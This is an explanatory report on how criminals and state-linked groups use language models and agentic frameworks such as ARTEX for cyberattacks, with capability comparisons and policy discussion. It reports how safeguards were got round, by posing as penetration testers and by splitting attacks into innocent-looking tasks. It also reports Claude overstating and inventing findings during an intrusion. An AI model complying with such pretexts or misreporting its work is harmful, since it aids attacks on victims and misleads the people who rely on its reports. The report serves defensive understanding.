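Criminals began selling their own chatbots in 2023, when open-weight models were much weaker. In July of that year, the email security company SlashNext described WormGPT, which its seller advertised on a hacking forum as a ChatGPT without limits. It reportedly ran on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters, and the seller claimed to have trained it further on material about malicious software. SlashNext found a fraudulent email written by WormGPT strikingly persuasive, but writing such an email is far easier than breaking into a network. The seller closed the service in August and blamed the publicity.

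If the seller's account is right, WormGPT was an adapted open-weight model, but many of its successors weren't. Trend Micro, another security company, concluded in *Back to the Hype* (2024) that criminals had mostly stopped trying to train models and were instead selling ways around the safeguards of commercial ones. In 2025 Cato Networks examined two chatbots still sold under the WormGPT name. It found that one passed its customers' requests to Grok, xAI's commercial model, with instructions to ignore the usual limits. The other ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French developer Mistral.

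Google's February tracker describes underground services that claimed to have their own model. The seller of one, Xanthorox, advertised a purpose-built, self-hosted AI, but Google found that it relied on several commercial products, including Gemini. It is not known whether other products have their own models. FraudGPT appeared in July 2023, and the first reports about it relied on its advertisements. Palo Alto Networks reported in *The Dual-Use Dilemma of AI* (2025) that WormGPT 4's makers would not say whether they had adapted a model or were bypassing the safeguards on someone else's.

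The advertisements give some idea of what customers wanted. Google Threat Intelligence Group found in November 2025 that almost every notable tool advertised on English- and Russian-language forums offered help with phishing, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Some tools had a free version with adverts and charged extra for image generation or API access. The forum posts don't show how well the tools worked, and sellers may exaggerate.

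If a chatbot sold to criminals passes requests to Gemini or Grok, the developer can find and close the account behind it, which cuts off every customer at once. No developer can do this to a service that runs an adapted open-weight model. Sellers also have less reason to pass requests on now that commercial models are no longer much better than the ones they can download.

### Open-weight models in real attacks

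In the best-documented early case, Google found in June 2025 that APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, was using new malware against Ukraine. Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL, and Ukraine's computer emergency team calls it LAMEHUG. The malware was disguised as an image generator. While the victim requested pictures, it queried a language model for Windows commands that would collect information about the computer and copy documents from certain folders. It ran the commands without checking them, then sent the results to the attackers.

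The model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight programming model made by Alibaba. Google Threat Intelligence Group had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation. The AI's contribution was modest, because a competent programmer could have written the same commands into the malware beforehand, as spies have done for decades. But a model can vary the commands each time, which can make the malware harder to recognise.

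APT28 apparently didn't have to adapt the model, because a request for commands that list a computer's hardware or copy some files looks harmless on its own, and system administrators make such requests every day. Rather than running the model privately, the group's malware, PROMPTSTEAL, sent its requests to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, probably with stolen access tokens. The model has 32 billion parameters and would take up 32 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, too much to hide inside a small program on a victim's computer. So although the model was open-weight, the attack depended on a company that could see the requests and cancel the tokens.

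#### TeamT5 on Chinese groups and DeepSeek

TeamT5, a Taiwanese company that tracks Chinese hackers, told Bloomberg in August 2026 that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to develop malicious software. TeamT5's chief analyst, Charles Li, called DeepSeek "the AI of choice for Chinese hackers", saying it was fairly powerful and had few safeguards against hacking. NDTV carried the story as *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*.

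TeamT5 based this on scripts and logs it had obtained in recent months, which are better evidence than the style of a finished program. It reported that a group called Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code, and that another, Huapi, attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. A third group, Teleboyi, used DeepSeek to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's web domains, which ordinary scanning software could also have done.

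The logs provide much stronger evidence for these groups' use of DeepSeek than for the claimed doubling. TeamT5 admits that it couldn't always identify the model. Even an accurate count of attacks would not show how many would have happened without AI, since the groups could also have hired more people or received more orders. Chinese hackers also use models from outside China. TeamT5 found another group, Slime22, using Claude Code to move through a Taiwanese technology company's systems. The group got Claude Code to cooperate by claiming that the operator was an engineer running security tests.

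TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3, Moonshot's stronger model, and thought it was too expensive for hackers to run. This is plausible given the model's size. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. It would therefore need five of the eight-chip servers that a thief of frontier weights would use. GLM-5.3, which came out a few days after TeamT5's claim, has 320 billion parameters and would fit on one of these servers.

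#### An agent that failed and an operator who didn't

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran DeepSeek as an agent and gave it orders through Telegram. The agent looked for targets, found attack tools and started attacks without further help. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agent tried to exploit a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications, but failed. The damage Unit 42 could confirm came from attacks the operator carried out by hand.

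Other cases may never become public. Kang Lee, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues in *Dark models* (2026) that attacks with Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop, partly because its developers don't report criminal use. That is a fair criticism of services that DeepSeek or Moonshot host themselves. But if hackers run published weights privately, the developer, whether Chinese or American, can't see the misuse and so can't report it or help stop it.

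### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Several organisations have measured how long it takes open-weight models to reach the hacking ability of the best closed ones.

| Open-weight model | Tester | Result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | Level with Opus 4.5 on short tasks; below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated network | 5 months on short tasks, over 7 in the network |
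| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | AISI | Level with Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 in simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Epoch AI | Level with the closed frontier of early 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | AISI | Level with Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) in simulated networks | 4 to 5 months |

The Epoch AI figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines results into a single index. If Barry counted back from August, the index puts GLM-5.3 level with models that came out before Mythos Preview, but Anthropic found it comparable to Mythos Preview itself. Both could be right, since Anthropic tested the ability to build complete attacks on software flaws, and a model may be better at that than at other hacking tasks. Open-weight models also appear to lag less in general ability than in hacking.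 By Epoch AI's measure, they have trailed by an average of four months since January, but CAISI (2026), using its own tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind overall.

A model's performance on one kind of attack can be a poor guide to its performance on another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covered attacks on a simulated company network and on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 completed the whole 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On the browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. According to The Decoder, this supports the charge that Moonshot relied on distillation, but a model trained entirely on its owner's data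 could have the same weakness.

By autumn Moonshot had a much better model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports results from three new simulated networks with stronger defences than the old one. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the full attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts, and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. With ten attempts each, differences this small could easily be due to chance, so the results support calling the models comparable but don't show that Kimi is better. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused nothing, and AISI did not have to modify it.

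Neither model got through Zero Energy, AISI's hardest network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. This gap is one reason to be careful with lags measured in months. If closed models improve faster than before, open models can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in ability grows.

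For attackers, however, the gap may be smaller than the tests suggest. UK AISI and CAISI measured the American models' full ability by switching off their server-side safeguards, which stay on for ordinary customers. Good software around a model can also make up for some of the model's weakness. Iozzo found in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* that such software closed most of the distance to Claude Opus on harder bug-finding problems. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to get the most out of the open models and probably underestimated them slightly.

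On the tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost AISI $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with easy targets could therefore use DeepSeek against about 45 of them for the price of using Opus 4.5 against one.

Some tests may instead overstate what the models can do. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed code from memory, which could reveal the planted flaw. It would have no such memory of a bank's private code. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects estimates of all these models' abilities more than estimates of the lag between open and closed models. Of the 13 attack scenarios, which required the model to work its way through a simulated network, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once. That was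 Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

### What restricting a model achieves

These measurements are central to the argument that restricting a model only delays attackers if anyone can download similar abilities a few months later. Anthropic largely accepts this. Fasano and colleagues say that limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations gave defenders a head start, and that comparable models "have now arrived". The head start lasted just under five months, from Mythos Preview's announcement in April to the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

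Uren goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wrote in June that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 running on a desktop computer, and should focus on securing networks. A model with that level of ability was openly available by November, when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, but it probably can't run on a desktop computer if it is anywhere near as large as Kimi K3.

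#### How much the time is worth

A five-month delay helps if defenders use it. Mythos Preview's users found more than 10,000 flaws in important software during this head start. Once a software company fixes a flaw and its customers install the fix, GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit that flaw on their systems, even after the head start ends. The total doesn't show how many fixes were written and installed, though. Software companies can't necessarily write fixes as fast as a model finds flaws, and hospitals or power companies may take months to install the fixes.

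Fixes can temporarily help attackers because developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads the change can work out what was wrong. Jaeho Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tested this with the Firefox browser. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases from fixes that had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. The more flaws defenders rush to find, the more such fixes they publish. A head start on attackers is therefore worth much less to a company that takes weeks to deliver an update than to one that can do it in a day.

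The delay can also recur with every generation of models, whereas Uren treats it as a single event. When Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5, OpenAI already had models that could break into a network neither of them could. As long as the lag continues, defenders with access to the best closed models can look for flaws with a better tool than attackers who depend on open ones. But every few months they have to find the new flaws before open models catch up, and an attacker with a stolen login to a closed model may not have to wait.

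Nobody knows how long open-weight models will lag behind closed ones. According to Martin, Britain's NCSC thinks they will probably match today's best closed models in 2027. If so, anyone may be able to download a model like GPT-6.2 Astra within about a year.

#### What defenders gain from open models

The organisations that most need to search their own systems for flaws are often those least able to send their code to another company. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that they can run an open-weight model internally on logs and vulnerability reports that must not leave the organisation. They then have to do their own monitoring and access control. Another advantage is that the developer can't withdraw or change the model while a security team depends on it. Losing access is a practical concern outside the United States. Martin reports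 that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Mythos under export controls.

Open models also help defenders outside programmes like Project Glasswing. A small software company can't count on an invitation, and a closed model with strict safeguards may refuse to run the same tests an attacker would. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3's abilities can benefit defenders, but they think its weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious users can do. Which effect is larger probably depends on the defender. A well-staffed bank can start using GLM-5.3 on its own code within days, while a town council with one technician gains almost nothing from the model and still faces attackers who benefit from it.

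This argument supports openness in general more than it supports publishing the strongest hacking model immediately. Defenders would have gotten the same benefits if Z.ai had given vetted security teams six months with GLM-5.3, instead of two weeks, before publishing the weights. The obstacle is commercial, because a company that waited six months would be publishing an outdated model and would lose users to a competitor that didn't wait.

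#### Controls on files already published

Once a model's weights are published, governments can ask a site to delete its copy, but they can't remove the copies on thousands of private machines. Licence terms don't stop criminals either. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires some companies that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. This gives Moonshot some control over legitimate hosts, but not over attackers who run the model on private hardware.

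Working through hosting companies is more promising. Very large models need several expensive servers, so many attackers will depend on a hosting company, as APT28 did even for a much smaller model. These companies can monitor customers, cancel stolen tokens and close accounts, much as a developer does for a closed model. These measures work less well for GLM-5.3, which needs only one server, and hardly at all for small models that run on a gaming computer.

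Governments can still try to influence what companies publish next. In August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, though OpenAI sells a competing product. Neither OpenAI nor the US government can decide what Chinese developers release. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that a Chinese developer may voluntarily accept some restraint, but it is unclear whether it would accept enough to matter, since attackers can use a model for years once it is published.

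## How AI agents carry out an intrusion

A language model by itself only produces text. To use one to break into a network, an attacker also needs software that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results to it. Agentic offensive frameworks do this, and they have spread quickly since the summer of 2026.

### The agent loop

A person gives the framework a target and a goal in ordinary language. A lead agent divides the goal into smaller jobs and hands them to other agents. Suppose one job is to list a company's public websites. The agent chooses a tool and writes a command for it, the framework runs the tool, and the agent reads the output. If the command failed, the agent changes it and tries again. If it worked, the output may suggest a next step, such as examining an old login page the company had forgotten. The cycle repeats until the agent finishes the job or gives up.

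*AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) describes a case, found by Italy's national cybersecurity agency, in which attackers ran six AI agents. One agent assigned tasks and reviewed the results, while the other five gathered information, mapped targets, found flaws, broke in and kept access. The agents worked in parallel and compromised large numbers of systems within hours.

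Long operations also need a memory, because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once and several days of hacking produce far more. The framework therefore stores findings outside the model, such as working passwords and the machines the agents have found, and gives them to an agent when they become relevant. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a group with suspected links to China that used an agent with this kind of memory against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. The memory recorded how the target's systems were connected and how this changed over time, so the agent could switch between tools without asking a person.

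The framework supplies the tools, the memory and the rules for passing work between agents. It can also pause for a person's approval before a risky step. The model handles the work that needs judgement, such as interpreting unfamiliar output and writing code to suit a particular system. A framework can be simple. According to CyberInsider, Google used the term for the chatbot and written instructions behind the six-hour credential campaign. Because the model is separate from the framework, a new model can make an old framework more dangerous without any change to the framework's code.

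### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company named GTG-1002. Smith's *Anthropic says it ‘disrupted’ what it calls ‘the first documented case’* (2025) reports that Anthropic had high confidence in this attribution. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

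The group had built its own framework around Claude. Anthropic's account shows how the work was split.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Picked the targets and persuaded Claude that the work was legitimate |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Very little |
| Finding a way in | Looked for flaws, wrote attack code and tested it | Approved the move to a real attack |
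| Moving through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Approved the use of stolen logins, especially on sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take and keep |
| Keeping records | Wrote up every stage | Probably used the access to bring in other teams |

The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. The framework also hid the attack's purpose by splitting the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. For example, the agent that checked whether a password worked could do so without information about where the password had come from. Anthropic eventually noticed the activity because it went on for so long.

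The group mostly used ordinary open-source testing tools and wrote its own code to connect them to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking models to other software. Anthropic concluded that the operation's strength came from coordinating common tools rather than inventing new ones.

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one of its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and exploit a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People contributed about 1% to 14% of the total time in these examples, which leave out the time people spent building the framework. Time is also a poor measure of importance, since a few minutes spent choosing the target can matter more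 than hours of scanning.

Only a handful of the thirty or so attacks succeeded. Anthropic says the victims included major technology companies and government agencies, so even a few successes could have been valuable to a spy agency. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported logins that did not work and "critical" discoveries that were public information. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

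#### Doubts about the evidence

Several security researchers criticised the report soon after it appeared. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, complained that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that defenders use to look for the same attacker in their own systems. He also noted that the techniques were standard and that existing security products could detect them. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group doubted that attackers could get a model to comply with their requests so much more than everybody else could.

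The report gives little evidence for such a large claim. Anthropic named no victims, published none of the operators' prompts and did not explain why it blamed the Chinese state. Its main evidence for autonomy is the operation's speed. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is faster than any person could type. This is good evidence of automation, but it does not show that Claude made the important decisions, and readers cannot check the 80% to 90% estimate.

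Anthropic does not seem to have published the missing traces in response. It said in the report that it had notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public. It also agreed with part of Beaumont's criticism, since it had itself argued that the group achieved so much with standard tools.

Tentler's doubt looks weaker a year later. Attackers have since obtained help from many models by presenting their work as authorised testing, and several governments have investigated intrusions run by agents. These cases make Anthropic's account easier to believe, but they cannot confirm the details of GTG-1002, for which Anthropic remains the only source.

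### ARTEX

GTG-1002 had to build a framework, but less than a year later anyone could download one called ARTEX. It is a tool for penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026, according to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), and criminals and spies were using it by August. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August, which would mean the abuse began almost immediately.

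ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT, DeepSeek or Kimi. The FBI reports that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's Flash family, because they were cheap, fairly capable and did not visibly object to tasks described as penetration testing. This finding comes from copies of ARTEX that investigators could examine, so it may not hold for more careful attackers. Banning an account also has limited effect, because the user can connect ARTEX to another company's model.

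Some attackers did not pay for the AI models they used. Amazon found groups with links to China using ARTEX to steal credentials for AI services on a large scale, Greig reports. The groups used the stolen credentials to run the model that searched for more credentials.

According to the FBI, ARTEX is particularly good at finding weaknesses in systems that get little attention, such as supplier portals, old services and apps for employees. A human attacker with limited time would probably concentrate on more promising targets, but agents can check every system. One neglected system may be connected to more important ones.

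#### After the developer withdrew it

On 8 October the developer, reportedly a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, said malicious actors had abused ARTEX, and denied responsibility for their crimes. The project disappeared from GitHub, but others had already copied and modified it. There is also a paid version, ARTEX PRO.

Each ARTEX user controls the agents through a console, a web page that outsiders can find if the user leaves it open to the internet. The FBI cited a count of more than 1,600 exposed consoles in early November. A later count was 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Hacker News. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because the later count includes every console seen between 1 June and 24 November, and some may since have gone offline.

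The figures show that withdrawing the original did not stop ARTEX from spreading, and publicity about its abuse may even have helped. They don't measure the number of attackers, because researchers and legitimate testers also run ARTEX, one attacker can run several consoles, and both counts miss consoles behind a firewall.

### The official warnings

The FBI issued its first notice on ARTEX on 13 November. It reported attacks around the world on government, finance, energy, health care and other sectors. It said some intruders had gone from first choosing a target to having an administrator's powers in under three hours. These were among the fastest cases, and the FBI gave no typical time.

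Published versions of the FBI notice differ on the damage from one attack, which involved customers of ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other companies' IT. The FBI's own version says the attack "enabled access to" more than 2,250 downstream customer accounts. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reprints the notice, mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to them. An attempted sign-in may fail, so 2,250 is not a reliable count of victims.

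On 1 December CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), its guidance on the whole class of tools. The agency reported "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators, and named ARTEX and four other frameworks as examples. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). CISA found that the frameworks let attackers target more organisations and try more ways in, but do not change their techniques or the flaws they exploit. Most of its advice is therefore long-established good practice.

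The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which describes ARTEX as one example of a wider shift to largely automated attacks. Constantin (2026) explains in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* that US agencies now use "super intelligence" as a label for AI in general. The FBI was not claiming that the attackers had a model more intelligent than people.

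The December notice describes how agents look from the victim's side, though it doesn't include victims' names or the number of incidents. The agents make decisions quickly, revise and resend failed requests almost at once, and immediately try any new login they find. These signs come from the agent loop, so an attacker can't easily remove them without slowing the agents down. Other signs are easier to hide. ARTEX sometimes leaves its own name in file names or in the label that a program sends to a website, but the FBI warns that attackers can change that label to something reassuring, such as "authorized".

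### The European Commission

On 22 October the European Commission detected an attack on its internal systems. It confirmed the attack on 19 November, after Politico reported it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier called it an "AI-generated cyber campaign" (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). This was the first cyberattack using an AI tool that the EU had reported, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

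The Commission did not name the tool. An unnamed EU official told Politico that CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' computers, had identified it as ARTEX. CERT-EU is in a good position to know, but its finding is public only through that official.

The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, affecting payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation. Some of the disruption may have come from the Commission's own response, because it took several services offline to protect them. Regnier said investigators had found no evidence of a data breach affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. However, the Commission notified some affected individuals, so the attackers may have reached some personal data. The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026) reports that most services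 were working again by the time of the announcement, but the full damage was still unclear.

Nobody has publicly identified the attackers or explained what the agents did. The agents might have found the way in, or they might only have searched the network after a person had broken into it. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers are using AI tools against important institutions, but it provides little evidence of how well the tools work without people.

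### Malware that consults a model while it runs

In the attacks above, the agents ran on the attacker's side. A few malicious programs instead query a hosted model from the victim's device, as PROMPTSTEAL did in Ukraine. Google has described three such programs that use Gemini.

The malware programs PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE request code from Gemini while they are running. HONESTCUE requests new ways to disguise its code, so that it can change itself before security software detects it. Google considers much of this kind of malware experimental.

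PROMPTSPY, Android malware that the security company ESET discovered, comes closer to a complete agent. It sends Gemini a goal and a written description of the buttons and text on the screen. Gemini returns an action and a position, and PROMPTSPY taps or swipes there. The first reports described it using this method to keep itself open in the list of recent apps. Google found that the operators could supply other goals, so the method could probably work for many tasks.

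Like PROMPTSTEAL, these programs depend on access that the model's host can withdraw. If Google cancels the API key, HONESTCUE can't get new disguises, and PROMPTSPY stops receiving instructions on where to tap. A model developer can't cut off ordinary malware this way, because that malware contains all its instructions.

However, cancelling a key disables only the functions that need the model. PROMPTSPY also blocks the "Uninstall" button with an invisible overlay and can record and replay the pattern or number that unlocks the phone, and neither function appears to need Gemini. Its operators can also send infected phones a new API key or control server address without reinstalling anything, and stolen keys are cheap. Google says it disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY, and in May it found no apps containing the malware in its official store.

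Attackers could avoid the problem by having the malware call an open-weight model running on their own server. Defenders would then have to find and block the server, as they already do with the servers that control ordinary malware.

### Where agents still fail or need people

False claims of success may be less of an obstacle than they were for GTG-1002. A framework can test many claims automatically, for example by trying a password to see whether it opens an account. The criminal who attacked thirty AI companies had a workflow that retested the agents' findings before accepting them, and the group that attacked the Japanese firm used a second framework partly to confirm flaws. Automatic checks help less with judging whether information is valuable. Someone has to know the subject or look it up to tell that a document Claude considers secret is already public.

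Agents also run into ordinary defences. The FBI notice on ARTEX records several attempts to move to the servers that manage a network's logins. Security software on the machines blocked every attempt. In one intrusion, the agents listed Windows computers that lacked a particular security product. This suggests that agents could get round such defences by quickly finding the few machines a company forgot to protect.

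The frameworks also send so many requests that Britain's NCSC considers them easy to detect, though it warns that future ones may be designed for stealth, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Being easy to detect matters more to a spy who wants to stay hidden for years than to a thief who needs three hours. Detection also helps defenders only if someone responds in time.

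Humans are sometimes involved for reasons other than the model's weaknesses. GTG-1002's operators approved each serious step, perhaps because spies have a lot to lose from a careless move. People will probably keep choosing targets even if agents become able to, because the attack is meant to serve the attackers' purposes. The models' technical limits are changing quickly. Claude's mistakes in 2025 are a poor guide to current models, two of which have solved AISI's hardest simulated network. But those tests had no active defenders, and most ARTEX users seem to rely on cheaper, weaker models.

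For many criminals, the hard part is now running the software. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that people on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors, offering to work for free to learn, and looking for uncensored models to connect to the frameworks. Gray expects someone to sell the framework and model together as a hosted service and charge by use, as ransomware gangs already do with their software. Customers would then not need their own framework or model.

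## Documented operations by state-linked and criminal groups

Spies and criminals can now use the same models and much of the same software, though they break into systems for different reasons. Anthropic's September 2026 report has the fullest accounts of how both work. The hackers it describes used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than Fable and Mythos. Google's shorter reports cover more groups, including some that used other developers' models.

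### GTG-20006, a Russia-aligned spying operation

GTG-20006 spied on ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies and defence companies, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic says its attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The methods and targets of one Russian-speaking operator, who went by JackPoterz, fit Russian state espionage. Anthropic does not say how confident it is, but the targets make a link with the Russian state likely, because few others would put this much work into spying on Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

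Spies have traditionally had to spend time writing new malware themselves once security companies learned to recognise the old version. GTG-20006 gave this job to AI agents. The agents checked whether security products detected the malware, and if one did, they changed the code, rebuilt it and checked again. Once no product detected it, they put the new version on disposable servers, ready for use against victims.

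Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory". It does not report how long a rebuild took or how often the rebuilt malware worked inside a victim's network. The method should work better against products that recognise known code than against products that monitor what a program does, because a rewritten password stealer still has to open the browser's password store.

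AI also ran much of the phishing. Automated workflows researched and registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for victims. The attackers mainly tricked targets into approving the attackers' access through the genuine sign-in process for their cloud email. Claude ran commands in victims' networks, collected passwords and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Human operators made each targeting decision. In the phishing work, they mostly stepped in to refine the written instructions the agents followed.

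The actor took email from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute, and copied mailboxes in bulk from at least two makers of drone parts. The actor also stole a complete software development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out its design, its suppliers and the details of an unannounced product. Another theft took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

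The actor attacked hotel guests through at least three companies that run guest WiFi, in attacks that Microsoft had also reported. It changed these companies' settings so that guests' devices connected to its own servers, where it tried to get the guests to install malware. It used guest records stolen from hotel systems to choose whom to pursue further. It also linked its own software to victims' WhatsApp accounts and switched off read receipts so they wouldn't notice while it copied their conversations. The targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

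Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, writes that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. Anthropic's figure counts organisations targeted in planning, reconnaissance or live attacks, so the number of break-ins may be lower. The figure also doesn't include every organisation the actor looked at, since its scans alone covered more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations.

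Anthropic does not say how GTG-20006 got access to Claude. Accounts under false names, a reseller and stolen keys are all possible.

### GTG-10007 and the search for zero-days

GTG-10007, the Changsha operation that involved two undergraduates, targeted about fifty organisations, including schools, retailers, energy and health companies, banks and government agencies. Its most unusual feature was a system that continuously searched for new software flaws.

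AI agents examined the software in network appliances, which connect and protect a company's computers. They guessed where a flaw might be, wrote code to exploit it and tried the code on a copy of the product in the operators' lab. When the code failed, they revised it and tried again. According to Anthropic, one such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic does not say how many of these turned out to be real. But in separate work, the operators confirmed in their lab that a major security product had several previously unknown flaws. Such flaws are especially useful to spies because companies rely on these products to detect intruders.

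Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and downloaded public material such as US military contract notices. A connected system summarised and scored the material in the style of an intelligence report. The operators built these systems, read the results and took over during some of the break-ins. The group took student data from an education company and got into a retailer's live systems. It also retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

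Anthropic calls this espionage but does not name a state sponsor. The agents collected the kind of material a government would want. But the operators did their hands-on work only against victims in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They may have been practising, or they may have left the foreign targets to another team. One of the students was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company, so some of the work could have been meant to impress an employer. With so little evidence about who gave the orders, "Chinese-speaking" is a safer description than "Chinese state".

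Anthropic describes a team with several parallel projects and shared tools, and two of its members were undergraduates. Otto's summary makes the operation sound smaller than it was by saying that two undergraduates ran the search for zero-days.

Anthropic banned the accounts it connected to the group. The company does not sell Claude in China, so the operators must have bypassed that restriction, but the report does not explain how.

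### Other groups linked to China, North Korea and Russia

Google's evidence about other state-linked groups mostly concerns preparation for attacks. The table combines cases from Google Threat Intelligence Group's May tracker and its September tracker, as summarised in SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

| Group | Country | What it used AI for |
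|---|---|---|
| APT45 | North Korea | Analysing known flaws and checking attack code |
| UNC1069 | North Korea | Supporting cryptocurrency theft at several stages |
| UNC2814 | China | Looking for flaws in router software and file-transfer programs |
| APT27 | China | Writing software to manage a network of relay devices |
| Basin Castle | China | Profiling targets, translating messages, writing malware and solving problems after a break-in |
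| APT24 | China | Gathering intelligence, developing attack tools and making propaganda |
| APT42 | Iran | Finding email addresses, researching targets and translating messages |

Google gives a cluster of activity a UNC number, short for "uncategorised", while it is still working out who is behind it. It uses an APT number when it is confident that it has identified a distinct group. Its identification of APT27 is therefore firmer than that of UNC2814, although it associates both with China.

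As a pretext, UNC2814 told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or an expert on embedded devices, then asked for help finding flaws that would let an attacker take over a router without logging in. Google does not say whether the group found any.

APT27 used Gemini to speed up work on a program for managing a fleet of devices. Google concluded from details in the code that the group was probably building a network to hide where its attacks came from. The program could pass traffic through three devices in a row, whereas a privacy service usually uses one. It also supported home routers and mobile WiFi devices, which would make an attacker's traffic seem to come from ordinary households.

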